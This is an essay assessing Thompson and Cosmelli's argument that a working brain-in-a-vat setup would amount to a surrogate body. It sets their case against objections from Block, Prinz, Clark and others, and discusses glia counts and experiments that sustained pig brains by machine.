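# Thompson and Cosmelli's argument that a brain in a vat needs a body

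## The view that the brain alone is enough for consciousness

In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, surgeons remove a person's brain, suspend it in a tank of life-sustaining fluid and wire its nerve endings to a supercomputer, which delivers the same electrical impulses that the brain used to receive from the body. In the usual version, the person notices no change. As far as she can tell, she is still walking down a street or eating ice cream, though she has no legs or tongue. Gilbert Harman described the scenario in 1973, and Hilary Putnam gave it its best-known treatment in 1981. Philosophers commonly use it to ask how anyone can know that she is not in a vat now, with nearly all her beliefs about the world false, if life there would feel just like life outside it.

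Most people who tell the story of the brain in a vat assume that the brain would have experiences, and that these would match those of a person with a body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, argue that this assumption underlies all the rival uses of the scenario. Even philosophers who deny that the envatted brain has false beliefs tend to grant that its mental life would feel the same as an embodied person's. Daniel Dennett calls such a story an "intuition pump", a device that draws out a conviction without arguing for it.

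In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli use the brain-in-a-vat scenario to challenge the view it usually encourages, that the brain alone is enough for consciousness. They argue that a vat good enough to keep a brain working normally would itself be a kind of body, so a science of consciousness should not look to the brain alone.

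### What the brain-bound view claims

Thompson and Cosmelli argue against the brain-bound view, which holds that brain activity alone determines what a person experiences and that the body matters only through its effects on the brain. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz calls this view internalism and lists Ned Block, David Chalmers and David Papineau among the philosophers who hold it. He adds that neuroscientists typically favor it too, naming Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Block calls it the orthodox view.

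Defenders of this view accept that people need their bodies. A stubbed toe hurts, and a brain without a blood supply soon stops working. Their claim depends on the difference between a causal factor, which helps bring an experience about, and a constitutive factor, which is part of what the experience physically consists in. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, gives the example of turning one's head and seeing something new. The movement helps cause the new sight, but it does not follow that seeing the thing consists partly in moving the neck, because the brain activity that follows the turn may be enough.

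Philosophers often put the view in terms of supervenience. Experience supervenes on brain states if there can be no difference in experience without a difference in brain states. Similarly, if two digital photographs have exactly the same pixels, one cannot show a smile and the other a frown. On the brain-bound view, a change outside the brain can affect experience only by changing something in the brain.

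It also matters which sort of consciousness is at issue. Creature consciousness is a creature's being conscious at all. A sleeper regains it when she comes out of a deep, dreamless sleep, whatever she notices first. State consciousness is having a particular experience, such as smelling coffee a minute later. Creature consciousness differs from being awake, since dreamers have experiences and patients in a vegetative state can be awake while apparently aware of nothing.

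To study state consciousness, neuroscientists may show a different picture to each eye, so that a volunteer's awareness switches between, say, a face and a house, and then look for the brain activity that switches with it. This work mostly identifies regions and networks of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. To study creature consciousness, they compare conscious people with people under anesthesia or in a coma, or compare waking with dreaming. Thompson and Cosmelli report that deeper structures, such as the thalamus and the brain stem, are crucial to creature consciousness.

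Much of this research looks for the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a given conscious experience. Block divides it into a core correlate, which distinguishes one experience from another, and a total correlate, which also includes the other brain activity that the core depends on. The core is like a radio's tuner, which determines the station you hear but plays nothing without the rest of the radio. Even a complete radio needs electricity and a broadcast. Philosophers call such requirements background conditions, and for a brain they normally include the rest of the body and the environment.

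Cosmelli and Thompson describe their opponents as holding that, given suitable background conditions, the total neural correlate is enough for consciousness, and the core correlate determines which experience the person has. On this view, the vat is one of the background conditions. If a tank and a computer can do everything for the brain that a body does, then the body is only one way of supplying what the brain needs.

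### Block's charge against the enactive view

Thompson and Cosmelli defend the enactive view, on which consciousness is a process by which a whole living organism regulates itself and deals with its surroundings. They count perceiving, acting, feeling, remembering and dreaming as forms of this self-regulation, and hold that all of them depend directly on the living body. The philosopher Alva Noë had earlier developed a version of this view for perception in *Action in Perception*. Noë held that seeing is exploring with a practiced grasp of how things will look as one moves. Someone looking at a cup knows without thinking how it would look from a step to the left. Since only some bodies can have such skills, Noë concluded that to perceive as humans do "you must have a body like ours".

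In a 2005 review of Noë's book in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Block objected that Noë had mistaken what causes experience for what constitutes it. Perhaps nobody could learn to see as people do without a body and the habit of moving it, but that would make the body only a cause of experience. Block argued that a pattern of brain activity directly determines a perceptual experience, and that if the pattern occurred, the experience would too, whatever the body was doing.

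Block framed the disagreement as one about the "minimal constitutive supervenience base" of experience. This is a set of conditions that guarantees a certain experience and includes nothing unnecessary to that guarantee. Noë would include the skilled, active body in this base, while Block holds that "nothing outside the brain is part of it". Block means a metaphysical guarantee, which has to hold in every possible case, however far-fetched.

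Block appeals to an outlandish case in which particles moving at random happen to form a freestanding brain in exactly the state yours is in now. This brain has no body and no past. Block holds that it would still have your present experience, although its states would not be about the things yours are about, because it has never interacted with them.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made much the same claim about ordinary brains in *Being No One* (2003), in a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote. He wrote that at any moment some neural correlate is just sufficient for what a person is conscious of, and that fixing all the properties of that correlate fixes the properties of the experience, however much the outside world changes. For example, a suitably stimulated brain in a vat could have exactly the experience you have as you read his book. The example is used here to justify leaving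 the body out of the explanation once the state of the brain is known, not to raise skeptical doubts.

The view raises a difficulty even for its supporters. Pautz, who thinks the evidence favors it, points out that an experience of a tomato is an experience as of something round. A brain formed by chance has never had contact with anything round and need not contain anything round, so its experience of roundness needs explaining. His answer requires accepting a substantial claim, that the link between an experience and the shape it presents cannot be reduced to any physical or functional relation, although brain states still ground it.

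Thompson and Cosmelli give two replies to Block. The first is that he misreads Noë, who was offering a framework for explaining perception. In that framework, one first describes perception correctly, as an interaction with the world, and then looks for the mechanisms behind it, which turn out to include the body. The correction is fair, but Block could accept it and still maintain that the same brain state would bring the same experience.

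They also ask what the chance-formed brain is supposed to contain. If it is only neurons and their connections, without blood vessels, immune cells or glia (the brain's non-neuronal supporting cells), it is hard to see how it would hold together long enough to experience anything. Even if it did, they find no reason in biology to think it would have any experience. They compare it to a stomach outside a body that goes through the same internal states as a stomach inside one. They argue that the isolated brain is not experiencing anything, just as the isolated stomach is not digesting.

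The comparison will persuade only those who already think that experience, like digestion, is something an organism does with its surroundings, and Block does not think so. Doubts about whether the chance-formed brain would hold together are doubts about physics, but Block's claim was about every possible case, so neither side can settle the argument about that brain. I think Thompson and Cosmelli have a stronger case about real brains.

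### Why this is not a dispute about functionalism

The brain-bound view is about where the physical basis of experience is located. It is easily confused with functionalism, which is about what makes something a suitable basis, wherever it is located. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organized and what its parts do, not on what it is made of.

Block accepts that the brain alone is enough for consciousness but doubts functionalism. He imagined a billion people who together carry out the functions of a single mind. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, quote him as saying there is "prima facie doubt" whether such a system has any experiences. He has doubts about machines too. Someone could also reject the brain-bound view and remain a functionalist. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 on functionalist grounds that a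 notebook which someone consults as readily as memory can be part of the physical basis of that person's beliefs, because of the job it does, though Clark refuses to extend this argument to conscious experience. Thompson and Cosmelli define the body they think a brain needs by its organization rather than its material, which is also compatible with functionalism.

### The evidence from neuroscience

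Pautz finds the usual armchair arguments for the brain-bound view unconvincing and relies instead on studies of color. To most people, blue looks more like purple than like green. In V4, an area of the visual cortex, the pattern of activity for blue also resembles the pattern for purple more than the one for green. The ways in which blue, purple and green surfaces reflect light do not follow this order of similarity. These findings are good evidence against theories that locate the character of color experience in the surfaces of objects. They are much weaker evidence against the enactive view, since someone who thinks that consciousness needs both a brain and a body can accept all of these measurements.

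In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Jesse Prinz argues that nobody has ever found cells outside the brain that are even candidates for correlates of experience. Such cells would have to vary with experience in both content and timing, as cells in the brain do. The brain represents every part of the body that a person can feel, and damage to the relevant area takes the feeling away, even if the body part is intact. Conversely, people who have lost an arm or a leg may still feel pain in the missing limb.

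Prinz adds cases in which normal interaction with the world has largely stopped. People floating in sensory deprivation tanks report visual hallucinations, and dreamers have vivid experiences that do not reflect their surroundings. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis lose control of their movements as the disease destroys their motor neurons, but they continue to perceive, which is a difficulty for any theory on which seeing requires the ability to move.

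None of these cases removes the whole body. A person with a phantom limb still has a heart, a gut and hormones in the bloodstream, all constantly interacting with the brain, and so does the person in the tank. The cases show that particular experiences can occur without particular limbs, movements or sensory input, but not that experience can occur without a living body.

Thompson and Cosmelli's more basic reply to Prinz is that he treats the problem as one of explaining state consciousness, and that the experiments behind his argument all use subjects who are already conscious and can report what they see. An experimenter who finds the brain activity that goes with seeing a face has found what makes that experience different from another. But she has not found something that would be enough for consciousness by itself, because the subject was conscious before the face appeared.

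Thompson and Cosmelli think the crucial problem is to explain why a creature is conscious at all. The deep brain structures that matter most for creature consciousness also help regulate the body, and they are densely connected with hormonal and immune processes, down to the level of cells and molecules. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore question whether anyone can be confident that an explanation of creature consciousness will involve only neurons.

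Prinz could reply that the thalamus and the brain stem are parts of the brain, so a defender of the brain-bound view can include them in the total neural correlate and still treat the body as a background condition. To resist this reply, Thompson and Cosmelli need a reason to think that these structures could not keep working as they do without the body, contrary to the usual assumption in brain-in-a-vat stories.

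## How the argument goes from life support to a substitute body

Thompson and Cosmelli look for that reason by treating the vat as an engineering project and asking what someone would have to build to keep a removed brain working exactly as it does in a person. They know of only one philosopher who took up this question before them. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1991) imagined evil scientists who steal a sleeper's brain and try to convince the victim that he is still up and about. Dennett distrusted philosophers' usual concession that such a trick is possible in principle, however difficult. He noted that by that standard people could climb to the moon on a steel ladder, and he thought that what cannot be done in fact is sometimes more interesting than what could be done in principle.

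In his story, Dennett takes the life support for granted and focuses on how the scientists could fake the victim's experiences. Cosmelli and Thompson examined the life support in their 2010 chapter, which contains most of the physiology. Clark discussed a draft of the chapter in 2009. Thompson and Cosmelli's 2011 paper shortens the physiology and adds more philosophy, including a test they take from the philosopher Susan Hurley.

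In their chapter, Cosmelli and Thompson argue that to show consciousness does not need the body, one would have to take the body away while everything in the brain stayed the same. Nobody can do this if consciousness depends on brain processes that cannot occur without a body. They therefore ask what a vat would need to keep the brain alive, work with the activity the brain generates by itself, and replace the stimulation that normally comes from the world.

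### Keeping the brain alive

A removed brain needs something to replace the skull and the fluid it floats in. The fluid carries off waste, so the vat has to keep renewing it. The brain also needs blood, or something chemically similar. Thinking suffers quickly when the supply drops, as it does when someone stands up too fast and feels dizzy.

The brain needs a blood supply that changes with its activity. When a group of neurons becomes more active, nearby vessels bring it more blood. Charles Roy and Charles Sherrington proposed such a mechanism in 1890, and functional MRI depends on it, since the scanner detects changes in the blood rather than neurons firing. The vessels respond to signals from neurons, which release substances such as nitric oxide, and from astrocytes, glial cells that touch the vessels. Artificial vessels would have to respond to all these signals, so Cosmelli and Thompson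 expect them to be about as sophisticated as real ones.

This regulation extends well beyond the skull, as the supply of glucose shows. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Active synapses release glutamate, which leads astrocytes to take more glucose from the passing blood. The brain can also raise glucose levels throughout the bloodstream. It causes the adrenal glands to release cortisol by way of the pituitary gland, and adrenaline by way of the nerves. Meanwhile, the pancreas releases less insulin, and muscle and fat take up less glucose, which leaves more for the brain. Cortisol also acts on receptors in the brain, and this feedback adjusts the signals that trigger its release.

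A vat would need a substitute for the adrenal glands, or at least a glucose supply that changed as if they were there. Similar feedback loops control salts and water. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that the vat could not only deliver what an engineer judged the brain to need, because those needs change from moment to moment with the brain's activity. They infer that the vat would have to maintain itself, taking in energy and regulating its own workings much as an organism does.

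The brain's need for responsive life support does not show that the vat must be a substitute body. A thermostat also responds from moment to moment without anyone's judgment, but it does not maintain itself, since someone has to repair it and pay for the electricity. Similarly, a vat might follow the brain's needs closely while technicians changed its filters and filled its tanks. The physiology is a good reason to expect the vat to be very complicated, but such a vat need not be anything like an organism.

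### Regulation in both directions

Cosmelli and Thompson argue that most brain activity comes from within, whereas people who imagine a brain in a vat usually assume that the vat is in control and the brain reacts to whatever the computer sends. They cite the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle's estimate that the brain needs no more than 1 percent of its energy budget to deal with demands from the environment. The brain's own activity also helps to control the organs that keep it alive. In a vat, the brain would have to regulate the pumps and artificial glands that in turn regulated its working conditions.

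To connect this point about survival with consciousness, Cosmelli and Thompson turn to the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp. Damasio proposes that the nervous system continually maps the state of the body, and that this map is the basis of a person's sense of being a self. Panksepp gives the central role to a region of the midbrain where signals about emotion meet signals about movement. They differ over the anatomy, but both think that a basic sense of self arises from the brain's regulation of the body and remains while the things a person sees and hears change. If they are right, a vat that broke these loops would threaten creature consciousness, not just particular experiences.

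The argument depends heavily on these theories. If they are wrong, a brain and its vat would still have to regulate each other for the brain to survive, but this might have no more to do with consciousness than the kidneys' filtering of blood does. Cosmelli and Thompson also cite brain scans in which certain areas of the cortex, some of which receive information from inside the body, are more active at rest than during a task. They say only that the scans are consistent with a resting brain monitoring its body, and it could equally be remembering or planning.

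### Damasio's remark and Shapiro's objection

In his book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio had applied his theory to the brain in a vat. He suspected that the brain might have "some mind" if scientists fed its cut nerves realistic signals, as if from a body. But he argued that the scientists would then have created a "body surrogate", confirming that a normal mind needs bodily input. He also doubted that their signals would match those of a real body responding to the brain's evaluations, as when a frightening thought makes the heart race.

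Shapiro (2004), in *The Mind Incarnate*, also argues that the mind is not separable from the body, but he finds Damasio's remark confused. If the scientists can copy the bodily signals exactly, the brain receives just what it would receive in a body, and Shapiro sees no reason why its mind would not be normal. If they cannot, Damasio is merely denying that the thought experiment makes sense.

Thompson and Cosmelli try to defend Damasio by denying that identical inputs guarantee identical states. The brain is a nonlinear system, in which effects are not proportional to causes and a tiny difference can grow into a large one, as happens with the weather. So two brains that started out almost alike could become less and less alike even if they received the same signals. Most signals that reach a brain also result from what that brain has just done. To match them, the scientists would have to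 keep up with activity they could not predict. Since physical processes are noisy, Thompson and Cosmelli think an exact match is probably impossible.

Thompson and Cosmelli are right that identical inputs do not guarantee identical states, but this does not show that the envatted brain would be abnormal. Two brains in ordinary bodies would also come to differ, and nobody would say that either had lost its normal mind. The vat has to supply the right sort of signals in response to whatever the brain does, but it does not have to keep the brain in the same state as an embodied twin. Thompson and Cosmelli leave open whether a brain could have some kind of creature consciousness with less than an exact match.

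### Matching the brain's own movements

A brain that was alive and conscious would still need stimulation to see a street or taste ice cream. For sight, the vat would have to stimulate every fiber of the optic nerve in the pattern the scene would produce. A recording would not be enough, because eye movements shift the image on the retina. Each time the brain commanded an eye movement, the vat would have to detect the command and immediately shift the stimulation to match.

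Dennett gave the example of a victim who believes he is at the beach and moves a finger through the sand. The scientists have to work out what the fingertip would feel for every movement he might choose. Dennett thought that even the fastest computer could not do this in time. The scientists also could not prepare all the answers in advance, because there would be too many to store.

Thompson and Cosmelli also argue that every stimulus makes the brain use fuel and upsets its chemical balance, so the stimulating devices have to work smoothly with the life support. They conclude that the brain itself must control these devices, and that "the best and probably only way" to arrange this is to give it real sense organs and muscles. These can be synthetic but not virtual, meaning that they must be working devices in the world rather than a computer simulation.

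The 2010 chapter supports this with studies of animals. In one, Brezina and colleagues modeled how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds. The slug's muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on what they have just been doing, so the commands from its nerves do not alone determine how it will move. The researchers concluded that the muscles and the chemical signals acting on them can be as complex as the nervous system that controls them. A vat that only read the nerve signals would therefore leave out part of what determines the movement.

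In another study, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues used computed sounds to let infant ferrets hear as if through the ears of mature ferrets. They found that changes during development in how the auditory cortex represents a sound's location seemed to come entirely from the growth of the ears. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that it matters which sense organs a brain has. But the mature ears were virtual, and the ferrets' brains still responded to them, so the study also seems to me to suggest that a simulated organ can work. Imitating an ear is much easier than imitating everything a person might touch. The case for real organs therefore depends on how much computing a convincing virtual body would take, and Dennett's estimate of that dates from 1991.

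### The vat as a surrogate body

The vat is now a system that feeds and regulates itself, and senses and moves under the brain's control. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore propose as their "null hypothesis" (an assumption that scientists keep until the evidence overturns it) that any vat that worked well enough would be a surrogate body.

Thompson and Cosmelli define a body as something that sustains itself and controls its own sensing and acting in the outside world. In the 2010 chapter, they explain sustaining itself as regulating the flow of matter and energy through it, and they apply both conditions to the brain and the vat taken together. Neither condition requires flesh, so a body of metal and plastic could qualify if its organization were sufficiently like ours, while a human corpse would not.

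Thompson and Cosmelli call their claim a "null hypothesis", which puts the burden of proof on their opponents, but it is not clear that they have justified this. A null hypothesis is usually modest, for instance that a drug has no effect, whereas the claim that every adequate vat would be a body is bold. It is more useful as a prediction. Someone could refute it by keeping a brain working normally in a device that did not sustain itself, or that had no senses and muscles of its own.

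Thompson and Cosmelli also hypothesize that the minimal realizing system for creature consciousness, the smallest system whose activity is enough for it, is a whole organism and not a brain. They describe this organism as a self-sustaining system of "some crucial set" of neural and other parts, but they do not say which parts, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. The hypothesis also goes beyond the claim about vats, since a brain might need a body to work even if consciousness consisted only in what the brain did.

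### Whether it is enough that we can imagine the vat

Many philosophers would say that none of this engineering matters, because a brain in a vat is at least conceivable. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that we can learn almost nothing from what is conceivable about how neuroscience should explain consciousness. This is a good reply to anyone who, like Metzinger, uses the vat to justify leaving the body out of a scientific explanation, but it does not address Block's claim, which is about every possible case.

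Thompson and Cosmelli also doubt that people who imagine a brain in a vat know what they are imagining. They ask which cells the vat is supposed to contain, as they do with Block's chance-formed brain, because nobody knows which cells consciousness requires. Nor does anybody know how neural activity could explain experience, so nobody can assume that a successful explanation would mention only neurons. They conclude that the mere possibility of a brain in a vat is "an empty scenario".

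A defender of the brain-bound view could put everything inside the skull into the vat, including glia and blood vessels, and run the thought experiment as before. And if we don't know what consciousness requires, we can't be sure it requires anything outside the skull. Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is stronger for hormones and immune signals, which pass between the brain and the rest of the body and so make the skull a less natural boundary than it looks.

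In making this point, Thompson and Cosmelli say that glial cells outnumber neurons nine to one, citing a 2004 magazine article. The figure is wrong. In *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain*, Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) trace how a ratio of ten to one was accepted for half a century without good evidence. They put the ratio of glia to neurons in the whole brain at less than one to one.

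The ratio varies between regions. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) counted more than 13,000 cells in one area of the human cortex and found 1.5 glial cells for every neuron. Even the number of neurons is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) found only two studies that had counted neurons across the whole human brain, covering nine brains in total, and concluded that the average could be from 61 to 99 billion. The mistake does little to weaken the argument, because whether glia matter to consciousness depends on what they do, not on how many there are.

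### Unplugging the brain

Thompson and Cosmelli take their test for a brain-only explanation from Hurley's *Varieties of Externalism* (2010). Hurley used the term "supervenience thought experiment" for cases like the brain in a vat, in which one holds the internal factors constant, varies everything outside and asks whether the experience would change. The method works only if the internal factors are unpluggable, meaning that one can move them from one set of surroundings to another without changing them. A lamp is unpluggable because it works the same way in the bedroom as in the kitchen.

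Thompson and Cosmelli argue that brain and body vary together, because a change in neural activity changes blood flow and body chemistry, which act back on the neurons. Anyone who wants to keep the brain's states the same therefore has to give it a body again, even though the thought experiment was supposed to take the body away. They conclude that the thought experiment cannot support an explanation of consciousness that mentions only the brain.

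If a surrogate body could keep the brain's states the same, then putting the brain in a vat would only move it from one body to another. The argument shows at most that a brain needs some body. That is a problem for anyone who wants to leave bodies out of the explanation, but it gives no special importance to the body a person was born with.

Thompson and Cosmelli also concede that experience may still supervene on brain states, even if nobody can unplug the brain from the body. Similarly, the right end of a seesaw cannot change its height unless the left end does too, so the height of the left end settles the height of the right. But nobody could explain why the seesaw moves by looking only at the left end, because the explanation has to include the weight at both ends. In the same way, there might be no difference in experience without a difference in the brain, even if explaining the experience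 requires the body as well.

Hurley and Noë went further and denied that experience supervenes on brain states. They appealed to people who adapt to goggles that make colors change as the wearer's eyes move. After adapting, a wearer can see a white object as white again, but with different brain activity from before. Thompson and Cosmelli are not persuaded, because the two kinds of brain activity could still share a more abstract pattern.

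Another case Clark describes shows how explaining an experience differs from finding brain activity that is enough for it. Researchers gave blind people a camera connected to a grid of stimulators on the back or tongue. After practicing moving the camera, the users reported something like seeing, such as an object looming toward them. One can ask which brain activity is enough for this experience, but Hurley and Noë asked why that activity goes with looming at all, and thought facts about neurons alone would not answer this. Clark replies that moving the camera may only have trained the brain, which could then produce the experience by itself.

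Block could therefore keep his view and still grant that neuroscientists need to study the body. But Thompson and Cosmelli also claim that the body belongs to the minimal realizing system for consciousness. This does not follow from the fact that scientists must mention the body to explain what the brain does. Thompson and Cosmelli would also have to show that the body does more for consciousness than keep the brain working.

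## Whether the body is part of consciousness or only supports the brain

In their 2010 chapter, Cosmelli and Thompson argue that the body does more for consciousness than keep the brain working. They say that if the brain processes crucial for consciousness cannot occur without a body, we would have reason to think that the body is constitutive of consciousness and not just one of its causes.

The same reasoning seems to make oxygen part of experience, because the brain processes crucial for consciousness cannot occur without it. People pass out within seconds when the brain's supply stops. Yet hardly anyone would say that seeing red consists partly of oxygen. It is more natural to say that oxygen keeps the neurons working and that the experience depends on what they then do. A defender of the brain-bound view can say the same about the body.

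Cosmelli and Thompson accept that something can be necessary for consciousness without being part of it. In an embryo, signals from other tissues cause some cells to become nerve tissue, and hormones later influence how neurons connect. Muscle twitches during sleep help fit the reflex circuits of the spinal cord to the shape of the body. Nobody would have a working brain without this history, but Cosmelli and Thompson do not dispute the usual view among philosophers that a brain's history is irrelevant to whether it is conscious now.

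### What two-way coupling adds

Cosmelli and Thompson's argument depends on how brain and body interact from moment to moment. If someone could switch consciousness on and off by changing the activity of neurons while everything else stayed the same, that would count against their argument, and they would probably conclude that the core basis of consciousness was neural. They think nobody could do this because, as with unplugging the brain, the neurons cannot change without the body changing too.

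This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment is possible, but it does not show that the body is part of consciousness. When two things always change together, an experimenter cannot vary one at a time to find out which matters, but it does not follow that both do. Close interaction does not make one thing part of another either. Two people talking on the phone constantly influence what each other says, yet each still produces their own voice.

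Coupling does not distinguish hormones from oxygen, either. Busy neurons use oxygen and draw in more blood, the brain stem adjusts breathing, and blood oxygen levels in turn affect the neurons. Cosmelli and Thompson could accept that breathing is part of the physical basis of consciousness, since they think consciousness is a way in which an organism regulates itself. But then they would be using the enactive view to interpret the coupling, which was supposed to support that view.

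They could instead say that the body gives the brain something oxygen does not, such as information about the body's state, which Damasio considers the basis of the sense of self. That is a real difference, but a defender of the brain-bound view can reply that the information affects experience only once it reaches the brain.

Cosmelli and Thompson also point out that nobody has clear criteria for telling constituents from causes in the biology of consciousness. People tend to pick out whichever factor plays the most striking causal role, and what is striking depends on what they want to explain. An investigator usually blames a house fire on faulty wiring and takes the oxygen for granted, but she would blame a fire in a supposedly oxygen-free laboratory on the leak that let oxygen in. If the distinction is this unclear, defenders of the brain-bound view cannot simply assume that everything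 outside the brain is only a cause. But defenders of the enactive view also need the distinction, because they count the body as a constituent of consciousness.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and knowledge, makes a simpler objection in a comment on a short article about the 2011 paper. He says that even the most basic version of the story includes some mechanism that stands in for the body, so the claim that the vat must be a substitute body is nothing new. He thinks the real question is whether a given set of experiences can have only one possible cause. He argues that "complexity doesn't prove necessity", so the difficulty of building a vat does not answer that question.

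Downes is right that complexity does not prove necessity. But Thompson and Cosmelli allow a surrogate body to be made of any material, so they are not claiming that experiences can have only one cause. They also have an answer to the charge that they have discovered nothing. Metzinger and others use the vat to argue that a science of consciousness can leave the body out, and Thompson and Cosmelli can fairly reply that the vat includes a substitute for the body.

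### Clark's answer to the chapter

Clark reconstructed the chapter's argument in a stronger form, which he called "dynamic entanglement plus unique temporal signature". Dynamic entanglement is the close two-way coupling of brain, body and world. Clark thought this coupling proved little by itself, because an experience might still depend, at each moment, only on the brain activity that the coupling had caused. Similarly, a television picture changes with the incoming signal, but the transmitter is not part of the machinery that produces the picture.

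A unique temporal signature is a pattern of brain activity over time that can occur in nature only when the brain interacts with the body or the world in a particular way. Noë had suggested that rolling wine over the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce exactly that taste. Clark compared this to a large orchestra that can play in a certain way only with its conductor. He thought it was unclear whether the body would then be part of the basis of the experience or only a cause of it.

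Clark agreed with Cosmelli and Thompson that the usual story of the brain in a vat cannot show that the body only supports the brain. Damage to a region of the visual cortex called MT can leave a person seeing the world as a series of still moments. Clark imagined putting a brain with this damage into a vat that did the missing region's work, so that the person saw motion again. This would not show that MT plays no part in how other people see motion. Similarly, if a vat does everything that a body does, the normal experiences of the brain inside it do not show that the body is only a cause of consciousness. If the vat does less, the test is unfair to anyone who thinks the body matters. A clever enough vat could even replace all but one of the brain's neurons, but this would not show that thinking depends on one neuron alone.

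This case undermines a favorite illustration of the brain-bound view, but it does not support the enactive view, because it shows only that something replaceable can be constitutive, not that the body is. Clark also did not think that better brain recordings would help settle the question. Researchers have tracked brain activity moment by moment as people looked at a picture that can be seen as either nuns or the face of Voltaire. But the picture was in front of them throughout, so the recordings cannot show that the brain activity would have been enough for the experience without it.

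### The timing argument

Clark tried to break this stalemate by asking how fast the physical basis of consciousness has to work. He relied on an idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, that the body is a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. A wall does this to sound, which is why you hear mostly the bass from a stereo in the next room. Eliasmith reasoned that the body's mass slows the passage of information from the brain to the world.

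Widely separated groups of neurons in the cortex can synchronize their firing to within milliseconds. On some theories, the brain uses this synchrony to bind pieces of information into a coherent experience. If these theories are right, Clark argued, a loop that runs through the muscles is too slow to take part, and the body can only supply the brain with input. He allowed that slow hand gestures might still be part of reasoning, which does not need such precise timing. Because the argument depends on unproven theories of synchrony, he concluded only that the machinery of consciousness is "probably" in the head.

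One of the three replies Thompson and Cosmelli gave in 2011 is that the body is not slow in the way the argument requires. Light passes through the eye and reaches the first stages of visual processing in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity. This is a fair reply to Clark, who described the body as filtering signals from the environment. But Eliasmith's point was about signals going the other way. An eye has to move before the brain can receive the results of the movement, and the speed of light through the lens does not shorten this loop.

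Thompson and Cosmelli also argue that if perception needs fast brain activity, that makes the activity a necessary part of the basis of perception, but not the whole of it. This seems right. An orchestra may need violinists who can play very fast without needing everyone to play fast. They add that the timing argument works only if one already thinks that perceiving happens inside a person, rather than being a relation between a person and her surroundings. Clark could answer that they are assuming the opposite, so this point helps neither side.

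Thompson and Cosmelli's best reply is that Clark's timing argument deals only with state consciousness. Particular sights and sounds come and go quickly, but creature consciousness, the condition of being awake, changes much more slowly, so slow processes such as the release of hormones could be part of its basis. Clark gives no reason to rule this out. Still, a condition that changes slowly can depend on fast processes. A fluorescent lamp can seem to glow steadily while it flickers a hundred times a second, and creature consciousness could depend on rapid brain activity in the same way. The reply shows that the timing argument doesn't apply to creature consciousness, but not that the body is part of its basis.

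### The brain and the stomach

Thompson and Cosmelli argue that if the enactive view is right about creature consciousness and perception, an isolated brain is like an isolated stomach that is not digesting. The comparison clearly explains what the enactive view implies, but as an argument against Block it assumes that view instead of proving it.

Digestion does not require a whole organism, since stomach juices will break down meat in a glass dish. People accept the claim that an isolated stomach cannot digest because digestion requires food and they imagine the stomach without any. A heart can keep beating for a while outside a body, though it no longer circulates anyone's blood. Experience could be like beating, which the heart does by itself, or like circulation, which requires the rest of the body. The comparison with the stomach gives no reason to prefer either view.

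### Pig brains kept alive by machines

Experiments on real brains can at least test the requirements the vat was supposed to meet: keeping the brain alive, letting the brain and its life support regulate each other, and replacing stimulation from the world. Researchers have used pumps to keep large animals' brains alive since the 1960s, when Robert White and colleagues isolated monkey brains. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) write in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* that such experiments generally produced only heavily suppressed electrical activity.

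The best-known recent experiment used the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, got the brains from food processing plants, 32 of them according to the news site ScienceAlert. They separated each brain above the medulla, the lowest part of the brain stem, which cut off its nerves and natural blood supply. For six hours, a machine filtered a cell-free blood substitute and pumped it through some of the brains at body temperature, in heartbeat-like pulses that the researchers had chosen. For comparison, other brains received a control fluid or no fluid.

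The blood substitute reduced cell death. Blood vessels widened in response to a drug, the brains consumed energy, and some synapses became active on their own. But Vrselja and colleagues found no brain-wide electrical activity, and a neurologist writing in *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out a return of consciousness. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the researchers were ready to use anesthetics and cooling to stop any organized activity that appeared.

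This experiment tests only the first requirement, keeping the brain alive. It does not show that a brain needs a body to be conscious. The brains had gone four hours without blood, which could explain the lack of activity. The fluid may also have contributed, but Shariff and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much.

Shariff and colleagues came much closer to keeping a brain working normally. They reported results from two living pigs under anesthesia, after separating the head's circulation from that of most of the body. For up to five hours, a pump supplied the head with blood in a pulse copied from a recording of a pig's arteries, while an oxygenator did the work of the lungs. Electrical activity on the surface of the brain and deep inside it stayed almost the same as before. They do not report cutting any nerves between the brain and the body.

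This result counts against the claim that a brain's life support has to regulate itself under the brain's control. The researchers adjusted the pump by hand, changed the oxygen supply hourly based on blood tests, and replaced lost blood with blood from other pigs. They describe no brain signal that controlled the pump. Their machine was more like a vat tended by technicians than like an organism, yet it maintained nearly normal electrical activity for several hours.

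The pig experiment does not refute Thompson and Cosmelli's argument. The vessels inside the brain could still direct blood to active neurons, and the donated blood presumably contained hormones. Problems might also have appeared if the experiment had run longer than five hours. Most importantly, the pigs were under anesthesia throughout, so the experiment tested life support and part of the two-way regulation, but not whether consciousness would have survived.

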